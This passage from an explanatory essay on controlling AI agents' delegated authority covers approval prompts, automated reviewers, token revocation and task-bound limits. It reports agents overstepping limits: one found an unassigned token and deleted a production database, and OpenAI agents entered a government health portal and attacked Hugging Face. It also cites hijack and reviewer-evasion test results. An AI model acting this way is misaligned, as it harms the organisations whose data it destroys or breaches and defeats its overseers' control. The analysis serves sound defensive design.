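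Railway's documentation supports each of them in part. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace, or one environment within a project, so Crane was wrong that nothing narrower existed. But none of these tokens is limited to particular operations. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* offers outside applications the role of viewer, member or administrator, none of which is close to "domains only". A token for the production environment alone would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but nothing in the documentation suggests that it would have protected the production volume. Customers had noticed the lack of limits on operations. In *API token read only access*, a support thread begun by mariocodesforfun, one user asks for a read-only token to make working with AI agents safer.

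Railway's handling of deletions also reflected who it expected to make them. Someone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to API deletions. It also recovered PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab. Crane wrote before the recovery, when he had only a three-month-old backup and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records.

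The incident is often used to argue for better scopes, and it supports that argument well, but it is a poor example of the picnic problem because Crane knew exactly which operations the token was for. Railway gave him no way to specify them, and a plain 2012-style scope covering only domains would have blocked the deletion. Nobody had given the agent the token. The unpredictable part was that the agent would look for a credential while working on something else, and use it.

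Permissions would have been harder to derive from the task in this case. Crane doesn't publish the instruction he gave, but a request such as "find out why staging can't log in" contains no amount or payee for a server to extract, and the server can't determine in advance which calls the repair will need. PAuth would probably have prompted the user before the deletion, but also before many of the harmless steps leading up to it. The published version also wouldn't have covered this request, because it runs inside servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. PocketOS's agent used none of those tools and sent its request directly to Railway's API, which accepted any valid token.

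## The assumption that a person reviews each approval

When PAuth cannot match an agent's call to its user's instruction, it asks the user. Many other schemes for controlling agents also fall back on an approval prompt, which stops the agent until a person clicks "allow" or "deny". The safety of the scheme then depends on whether that person reviews the request before clicking.

A review is meaningful if the reviewer sees the action, understands what it will do, has time to consider it, can refuse it, and sometimes does refuse. A click to approve without these conditions still records consent and tells an auditor whom to question later, but it gives the auditor no reason to think the reviewer would have stopped a bad action.

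The definition should include refusals because a log records that someone clicked, but not whether they paid attention. Someone who approved 2,000 requests and refused none may have received only good ones, so her record doesn't prove that she was careless. But it also doesn't show that she would have caught a bad request.

Often the approval prompt itself makes review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

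*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems that request approval while an agent is running. Most ask for approval of one command or call at a time. This is a convenient point for software to pause, but a person may need to see the surrounding commands to know whether that one makes sense.

### Older findings on attention

Researchers studied how people attend to permissions and automation before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied how people respond to the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before installing an app. They report that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and that 3% of the 308 people in their online survey answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

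*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that showing users a prompt does not ensure that they understand the request. It also points out that the Android studies dealt with access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent may request commands that it chooses during the task. A phone user could in principle learn what a short, fixed list of permissions meant, but a developer supervising an agent may be asked to approve a command they have never seen before.

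Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) concerns the operators of industrial plants and other automated systems. She observes that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then rely on the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. If a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions as they happen.

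### Three hundred calls at twenty seconds each

South gives an example in which a reviewer could not keep up. A marketing analyst tells an agent to "Reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate" (the share of viewers who click on an advertisement). Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds.

Suppose the agent needs to make 300 calls and the analyst takes 20 seconds to review each one. Her review takes 6,000 seconds, or an hour and 40 minutes. If the agent could have made all the calls in ten seconds, review makes the job take 600 times as long. By the time she reaches the last bid, the prices it was based on are more than an hour and a half old.

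The table extends the calculation to several agents, each making 300 calls an hour. The last column shows how long one person could spend on each call if she kept pace and took no breaks.

| Agents | Review time per hour of agent work, at 20 seconds a call | Time per call if one person keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3 seconds |
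| 10 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1.2 seconds |

The analyst already falls behind when reviewing one agent's calls. With four agents, she can keep up only by glancing at each call, so a company that expects her to keep up has in effect decided to go without her review.

The 20 seconds are an assumption, and grouping the calls would change the result. She might read all 300 changes in one sorted table in five minutes, and she would probably judge them better, because she can't tell from a single bid whether the total stays within budget. South concludes that for agents this fast, limits set in advance have to replace approval of each action.

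### What people do with the prompts

The largest body of data on real approval prompts comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

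An approval rate of 97% is hard to interpret alone, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless. A test of whether people catch dangerous commands has to include dangerous commands among those they review.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

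The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared. This suggests that showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

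The study may understate how carefully developers review approvals, because the testers were working on someone else's code in a place where nothing they valued could break. A developer guarding her own production database might be more careful. The study also came from a vendor that wanted to make the feature being tested the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these effects could be large without closing it.

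Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

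Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Bucci and colleagues consider this a rational response to a system that applies the same check to everything. To stop the interruptions, users grant the agent broad authority and end up less protected than they would be under a system with fewer prompts.

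### From approving to watching

Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

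Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop," where experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, stressing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced ones. They intervene in only 9% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who the user is.

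Even when approval prompts stay on, people may also watch an agent's output instead of reviewing each request carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of coding agent use, found that developers who watched the output and interrupted when needed were less careful in reviewing approval requests. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so for the rest, an action that nobody noticed at the time might leave little to examine afterwards.

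Agents provide some of the oversight themselves by stopping to ask questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

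The company examined nearly a million tool calls that its customers' agents made outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, though this is an upper limit because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for the most complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

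### Asking only when the consequences warrant it

One possible remedy is for the analyst to review only the irreversible calls. If those were 0.8% of her 300 calls, she would have two or three to review and could spend five minutes on each.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. The second is not necessarily safer, though most people would say it is, because the reviewer has limited attention. If she uses it on routine requests, she has less left for the dangerous one.

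*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval, and some are forbidden. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, since an action that is easily reversed may not need approval beforehand. Users can do the sorting themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a software background write plain-language rules about the consequences they will accept, and the system can refer a decision to them while the agent is running.

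Any such sorting depends on someone correctly judging the consequences in advance. Someone who knew Railway's dashboard, where a deletion could be undone for 48 hours, might have classified "delete volume" as reversible. An agent could then have deleted a volume through the API, which had no undo, without asking anyone for approval.

Small actions can also add up. Each of the analyst's bid changes may be minor and easy to reverse, but together they could use up the month's budget in an afternoon. A rule applied to each call separately won't trigger a prompt for any of them, so she also needs a limit on total spending.

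### Asking someone who is elsewhere

A reviewer who has only a few important decisions to make may not be at her desk when they arise. In another of South's examples, an agent spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's laptop, personnel record and benefits, and finds that the signing bonus exceeds company policy. With CIBA, the standard for sending approval requests to a person's phone, the exchange works like this:

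1. The agent sends a request to the authorization server. The request identifies the manager who can decide, the access the agent needs and a short message, such as "Signing bonus 8,000, policy limit 5,000".
2. The server gives the agent a reference number and contacts the manager's phone. The agent carries on with the laptop and the benefits.
3. The manager proves to the server who she is, reads the message, and approves or refuses.
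4. The agent obtains the result in one of three ways. It can check with the server at intervals (poll), wait for a notice that the result is ready and then collect it (ping), or receive the full result directly (push).
5. If the manager approved, the result includes an access token, which the agent presents to the payroll system. If she refused or never answered, the agent has no token for the bonus.

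This makes a real review easier. The manager can take an hour to find out why the bonus is so high, and if she refuses it, the rest of the job can still go ahead.

CIBA doesn't guarantee that the approver understands what she is approving. The software requesting approval supplies the message she sees, so a mistaken agent may send a mistaken description. The token may also permit more than the message describes if the agent requested the general `payroll.write` scope instead of making a Rich Authorization Request for a single bonus.

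CIBA also doesn't reduce the time needed to review requests. Three hundred requests take as long to read on a phone as on a computer screen, and on a phone they can interrupt a person's time off. South therefore pairs CIBA with an automatic risk assessment that lets routine requests through and sends only unusual ones to the phone.

### Proof that a person approved

Some agents operate a web browser, using the same buttons as their user. South notes that a service can hardly tell such an agent's actions from the user's. A click on "I approve" in that browser is therefore weak evidence that a person approved anything.

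Stronger approvals require something that the agent cannot produce. A bank might send the payment details to the customer's phone, where her fingerprint unlocks a secret key that never leaves the device. The phone uses the key to sign the amount and payee, and the bank checks the signature before it pays. An agent that controls the browser on her laptop can't provide the fingerprint or use the key. It also can't use the signature to approve a different payment, because the signature covers the payment details.

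An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets a tool send the user to a trusted web page to enter credentials or complete a payment, so the sensitive information never passes through the software that runs the agent.

A signature of this kind proves that the person was present and approved those details, but it can't prove that she read them. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers were present and made their own decisions, and most approved the dangerous command. These methods protect against approvals that no person gave, not against approvals that a person gave without looking.

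### A model as reviewer

To deal with inattentive reviewers, Anthropic has another model do most of the reviewing in what it calls auto mode. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's subscription plans.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, and the developer can inspect and undo them. Unless the user has approved them in advance with a narrow rule, other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

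The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, tuned to block when in doubt, clears most actions. If it flags one, the model examines the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the complete system on three sets of actions:

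| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Let 17% through |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go | Let 5.7% through |

The middle row matters most for delegated authority, but it is also the least certain. Its 17% rate represents nine of 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as authorising it. The problem of interpreting instructions therefore also affects the reviewer.

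Ambiguity seems to make a large difference. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 ambiguous scenarios from running software systems, in which auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic's testers and its classifier faced clearly dangerous commands. The two results are compatible if auto mode is good at recognising danger but much worse at judging what a vague instruction allows. The article cites the 93% approval figure, so the test probably predates Anthropic's later changes.

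The company has also commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the newest Claude models gave way only 0.09% of the time on average without it. In the same tests, the effect of a reviewer was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated review.

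Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the large study, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

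A model can judge whether an action fits what the principal said, but even a more accurate model can't supply consent that she never gave. If the policy limit for a bonus is 5,000 and nobody has authorized more, an automated reviewer can refuse a larger bonus or pass the question on, but it has no authority to approve it.

### Where a person's approval is worth having

Critics of routine approval argue that it becomes a harmful formality. They say it uses up people's attention, drives them to switch off the checks, and makes the person who clicked responsible for an action she had three seconds to consider. Anthropic warns against requiring humans to approve every action, because doing so creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without stopping, but the experiment with the 1,053 testers and the older findings on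 attention also support its view.

Defenders of approval can reply that these results come from a poor version of it, in which repeated requests to approve shell commands interrupt someone trying to finish a coding task. By contrast, a finance manager deciding on one large bonus knows things that no transcript contains, such as a promise made to the candidate over lunch, and the decision is hers to make. Some laws also require human oversight, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

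None of the experiments described here tested rare, well-explained approval requests sent to the person who would bear the consequences. People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do engage when asked about something they can judge, although many of those rejections may have been about the approach rather than safety. The evidence against requiring approval for every command is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against requiring approval for a few important decisions.

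| Action | Arrangement that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading project files, or editing them where changes are easy to undo | No prompt, but a log | A mistake costs little to correct |
| Hundreds of bid changes | One approval of the plan and a limit on total spending | The total matters more than any single bid |
| Frequent commands that affect systems outside the project | An automated reviewer that refers doubtful cases to a person | There are too many for a person to read |
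| Paying a new supplier a large sum, deleting a production database, exceeding a policy limit | Approval by the responsible person, on a separate device, with the full details | Such decisions are rare, hard to reverse and may depend on facts that only she knows |
| Cutting off a compromised laptop | Authority granted in advance, with human review afterwards | Waiting for approval could do more damage than a mistaken disconnection |

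Many organisations leave these choices to whoever is using the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy developers allowed varied much more between developers than between kinds of activity, so two colleagues may give the same agent very different freedom to change the same database. The study recommends that teams agree on which actions need approval and who checks their effects.

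## The assumption that someone can step in before much is done

Companies that no longer approve each action usually expect to be able to stop the agent if it goes wrong. How well this protects them depends on how much the agent can do before someone stops it.

The exposure is how much an agent does before someone stops it, which is its rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. That time includes noticing the problem, deciding to intervene, revoking the agent's access, and waiting for the revocation to take effect.

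*exposure = actions per second × (time to notice + decide + revoke + take effect)*

When the shop's engineer worked by hand, she made about twenty queries an hour, so that is roughly how many she could have made if her manager had needed an hour to stop her. Suppose the shop now gives another agent permission to delete duplicate order records, and it begins deleting genuine ones at ten a second. It has just received a token that lasts an hour, and the database gateway cannot check whether the token has been revoked.

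| Stage | Time | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer notices | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| She decides that the deletions are wrong | 3 minutes | 1,800 |
| She finds the right page and revokes access | 2 minutes | 1,200 |
| The token remains usable until it expires | 50 minutes | 30,000 |
| Total | 1 hour | 36,000 |

Five-sixths of the deletions happen after she revokes access. If the grant had allowed only 50 deletions, the gateway would have blocked any more after five seconds, however long she took to step in.

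Ten actions a second is fast for an agent that calls its language model before each one, but not for an agent that writes a script to do the work, or for a group of agents working in parallel. Exposure also counts actions, not their harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request, so a limit of 50 would not have helped.

### Why a revoked token keeps working

Many access tokens contain everything a gateway needs to check them, including the scope, the expiry time and the authorization server's signature. The gateway verifies the signature with a key it already holds, without contacting the authorization server. This check is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But a revocation changes only the authorization server's records, which the gateway does not consult. After a revocation, the agent can't renew its token but can keep using the current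 one until it expires.

The gateway could instead check the token with the authorization server on every request, a method called token introspection. This adds a network trip to each request, and the operator must choose what happens when the authorization server does not respond. If the gateway lets requests through then, a revoked agent can keep working throughout the outage.

Revoking an agent's access takes longer when the agent uses several services. South describes agents that sign in to a tool server, which then signs in separately to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. The Model Context Protocol does not yet fully standardise that second sign-in, so developers build their own. Revoking the agent's access to the tool server may therefore leave the tool server's access to GitHub intact.

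South recommends removing an agent's identity, as well as its current credentials, when a company retires the agent or suspects it has been compromised. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across their systems. A proposed extension would let an administrator delete an agent once and have every connected system remove its access, but each system would still have to receive the deletion and act on it.

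Even with a perfect network, an agent's action could still go through just after its access is revoked. Suppose the engineer revokes access at the moment the agent sends a deletion. The gateway finds the token valid, and the revocation arrives a few hundredths of a second later, when the database is already removing the record. Bucci and colleagues call this race unavoidable. They describe the two events as concurrent in the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's sense, meaning that neither could have influenced the other, because no message had time to pass between them.

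They conclude that the speed of revocation matters less than whether the enforcement point requires the current state of authority before it acts. The two are hard to separate for a fast agent. If an agent makes ten deletions a second, a 40-millisecond race lets through at most one, while a ten-second delay lets through a hundred.

Revoking an agent's authority may also fail to stop work that a service has already accepted. If the agent has queued 5,000 emails, the mail service may send all of them unless someone cancels the queue too.

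### Telling services about a revocation

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is meant to shorten the last stage, in which a revocation takes effect. It defines how one system (the transmitter) sends security events to another (the receiver). If the shop's authorization server is the transmitter and an outside mail provider is the receiver, the exchange works like this:

1. The mail provider subscribes to events about the shop's accounts.
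2. The engineer revokes the agent's access at the authorization server.
3. The authorization server sends the mail provider a short signed message that identifies the agent's session and marks it as revoked.
4. The mail provider checks the signature, finds the matching session and ends it.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol defines many of the events that these messages report, including revoked sessions, changed credentials, and devices that no longer meet a company's security rules. Under continuous access evaluation, a service reconsiders access when such a message arrives instead of waiting for the token to expire. Between messages, it can still check tokens offline, which avoids the extra network trip that introspection adds to each request.

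The arrangement covers only services that subscribe, and each receiver decides how to respond to a message. It also can't stop what the agent does in the ten minutes before the engineer revokes access. A monitoring program could revoke access without waiting for her, but it would have to detect that the deletions were wrong even though the agent has permission to delete records.

### Limiting the number of operations

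The table compares these remedies for the shop's agent, assuming that the engineer always takes ten minutes to notice, decide and revoke.

| Arrangement | Deletions stop after | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked offline | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, checked offline | At most 15 minutes | At most 9,000 |
| One-hour token, with a revocation message that takes ten seconds to arrive | 10 minutes 10 seconds | 6,100 |
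| Introspection on every request | About 10 minutes | About 6,000 |
| Limit of 50 deletions | 5 seconds | 50 |

Faster revocation can't bring the total below about 6,000, because the engineer's ten-minute delay remains. A limit on the number of operations is the only arrangement in the table that doesn't depend on her. OAuth already uses such a limit for the authorization code, which a client can exchange only once. OAuth access tokens have an expiry time but no standard field for a maximum number of uses, so a company that wants that limit has to build it.

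The limit holds only if the gateway attaches the count to the grant, because an agent that gets a fresh allowance with each new token has no real limit. The gateway also has to reserve a place in the count before it forwards a request. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together when only one deletion is left, it could forward both. And it has to count records rather than commands, since a single database command can delete 10,000 records.

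Counting is harder across several services, as with the travel budget that two companies had to share. The services can use one counter, but then each must contact it over the network before acting, a step that offline checks avoid.

Someone also has to choose the limit. If the shop has 60 duplicate records, a limit of 50 stops a good agent before it finishes, and a person has to approve more deletions. If the company sets the limit at 5,000 to avoid this, a faulty agent can delete nearly as many records as it could with introspection on every request. The limit suits jobs whose size is roughly known beforehand, even when nobody can predict the individual steps.

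### What stock markets require

Brokers faced the same problem with trading software long before AI agents existed. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calculated the possible exposure in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). Trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 orders a second, a faulty program that repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody detected it for two minutes.

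The rule also concerns delegated authority. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for every order, but might not know what customers were doing in its name. The SEC cites an estimate that orders sent this way without any checks by the broker made up 38% of daily trading volume on the US stock market.

Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must have direct control of these checks, with narrow exceptions. Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades, but the SEC does not consider controls adequate if they act only after a trade.

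In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff said that a person may do the checking when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the broker needs automated checks before the trade. This applies even to a deal that people negotiated face to face and then entered into a trading system.

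### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested the function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

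The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short.

Knight's senior staff noticed the problem quickly, when they saw positions building up in one account at the market open. Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails before the open that mentioned a router error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, it removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those as well. Someone who steps in can therefore make a system act faster before managing to stop it.

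The monitoring screen issued no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Rejection of orders that would exceed a preset capital limit | The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected it to the entry of orders |
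| Rejection of erroneous or duplicate orders | Some checks came before the router, but none compared the orders leaving it with those entering |
| Procedures for managing the risks of market access | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Regular review of the controls | Reviews did not consider whether the router might malfunction |

At the average pace of that morning, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A working link between the limit and the router could have stopped the orders before anyone had read the screen. Knight knew how to build such a link, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

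Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule did not ensure that brokers installed the controls. Knight's chief executive had signed a certification in March 2012, believing that the firm complied. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has also found firms with no pre-trade order or capital limits, especially on some electronic bond platforms.

Knight's software followed fixed instructions and still acted faster than the people watching it could respond. Regulators had already decided that brokers needed automatic limits. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that does many kinds of work. A broker can add up its exposure in dollars across every stock it trades, but no common unit covers reading a file, sending an email and deleting a customer's record. A limit on the number of operations counts all three equally unless someone assigns them different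 weights.

### How long notice took in 2026

Delays were much longer in two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In both, the agents acted without a valid grant from the organisation whose systems they entered, so the incidents are evidence of slow detection, not of stale permissions.

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the answer and opened non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate figures, and individual claims are stored separately. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, reconstructs the response to the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

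| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of its inbox | 84 |
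| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. | 88 |

(Some accounts give the date of access as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

OpenAI found the access only because it was reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and it took another 29 days to tell the agency. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in Information Age, quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests. Those refusals could have been an early warning, like Knight's 97 emails, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone acted on them.

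The notice was also incomplete. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated this and described the impact as low. By the end of the month, OpenAI had said that the model accessed credentials and internal files, as A News reported in *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI has still found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

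The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, came to light faster. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet identified its own agents as the source. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that they were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

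METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Even if each agent took a minute over every action, the group would perform more than ten actions a second.

In both incidents, the unauthorised activity that prompted the response was over before OpenAI identified it, so faster revocation afterwards could not have prevented it. Services Australia had no token to revoke, because the agent had entered without an account or password, and the agency had to take the whole portal offline. OpenAI says it has since added monitoring, which can shorten the time to notice, and network restrictions, which can block an agent's request before anyone notices it. Two incidents can't establish how long notice usually takes, and both occurred during internal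 training or testing, where no customer was waiting for a result.

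## The assumption that authority ends when the task ends

At Knight and at OpenAI, people were looking for software that had done something wrong. But an agent that is doing exactly what its principal asked can also lose its justification for continuing, because the principal no longer needs the task done.

The credential lifetime is how long an agent's tokens keep working, including any renewals. The task lifetime, which Bucci and colleagues call the mission lifecycle, is how long the purpose behind the grant holds. They point out that a mission can end before its credential expires.

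When the shop's engineer worked her ticket by hand, she closed it and logged out, so the task and her access ended at almost the same time. The company never had to write down what "done" meant, because she knew what it meant and acted on it. If she had forgotten to log out, her open session would not have sent any queries by itself.

### The query at 3:01 in the morning

Suppose she gives her agent the ticket at 2 p.m., and at 5:30 the payment provider admits that it sent the charges twice. She closes the ticket and goes home, forgetting the agent, which is still comparing orders on a company server. Its access tokens last an hour, and it renews them automatically. At 3 a.m. it gets its tenth new token since the ticket closed, and a minute later it sends another query.

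| | First query, 2:01 p.m. | Query at 3:01 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Registered with the company | Registered with the company |
| Person who consented | The engineer | The engineer |
| Scope | `db.read` | `db.read` |
| Token | Valid | Valid |
| Ticket | Open, but the gateway has no record of it | Closed, but the gateway has no record of it |

McGuinness, who also drafts extensions to OAuth, gives a similar example involving a database and a closed ticket. In another example, a finance chief's agent is still collecting confidential figures at 2:05 p.m. for a presentation that the board approved at 2:00. Like Bucci and colleagues, he calls this ghost execution.

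An agent that finishes its own work usually stops, so ghost execution can happen only when the task ends without the agent learning of it, such as when someone else solves the problem or cancels the project. A token left behind by an agent that has stopped is a different danger. It is no longer in use, but a thief or another agent might find it, as PocketOS's agent found the token for domains.

A few extra queries at night may do no harm, but an agent that keeps ordering parts for a cancelled product wastes money with every order. Nobody knows how often either happens, and the examples of ghost execution from McGuinness and from Bucci and colleagues are hypothetical.

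### A check with one fact missing

Bucci and colleagues' comparison with the time-of-check-to-time-of-use bug fits the delay in the shop's case. The engineer needed the data when she approved the grant at 2 p.m. but no longer needed it at 5:30.

The usual fix for the file bug is to remove the gap, for example by opening the file first and then checking the open file. A similar fix wouldn't help the shop, because no record connects the grant to the ticket, however often the gateway checks. The timing of the check will matter only once the shop creates that record. The shop will then have the ordinary form of the bug, since the ticket might close just after the gateway looks it up.

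### Why newer credentials don't solve it

If the shop shortened its tokens from an hour to five minutes, the agent would renew them 114 times instead of ten between 5:30 p.m. and 3 a.m. Every renewal would succeed, because the authorization server doesn't check whether the work is still needed.

Credential rotation, which replaces stored passwords and keys on a schedule, has the same weakness. McGuinness describes a rotation at 3 a.m. that gives an agent fresh credentials for a mission that somebody had cancelled at 2 p.m.

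Just-in-time access gives an agent permission only when needed and only for a set period, so someone has to estimate how long the job will take. If the shop had allowed access until 9 a.m., the 3:01 query would have fallen inside the window. If a job takes longer than expected, the company has to extend the window, and an automatic extension doesn't show that anyone still wants the result.

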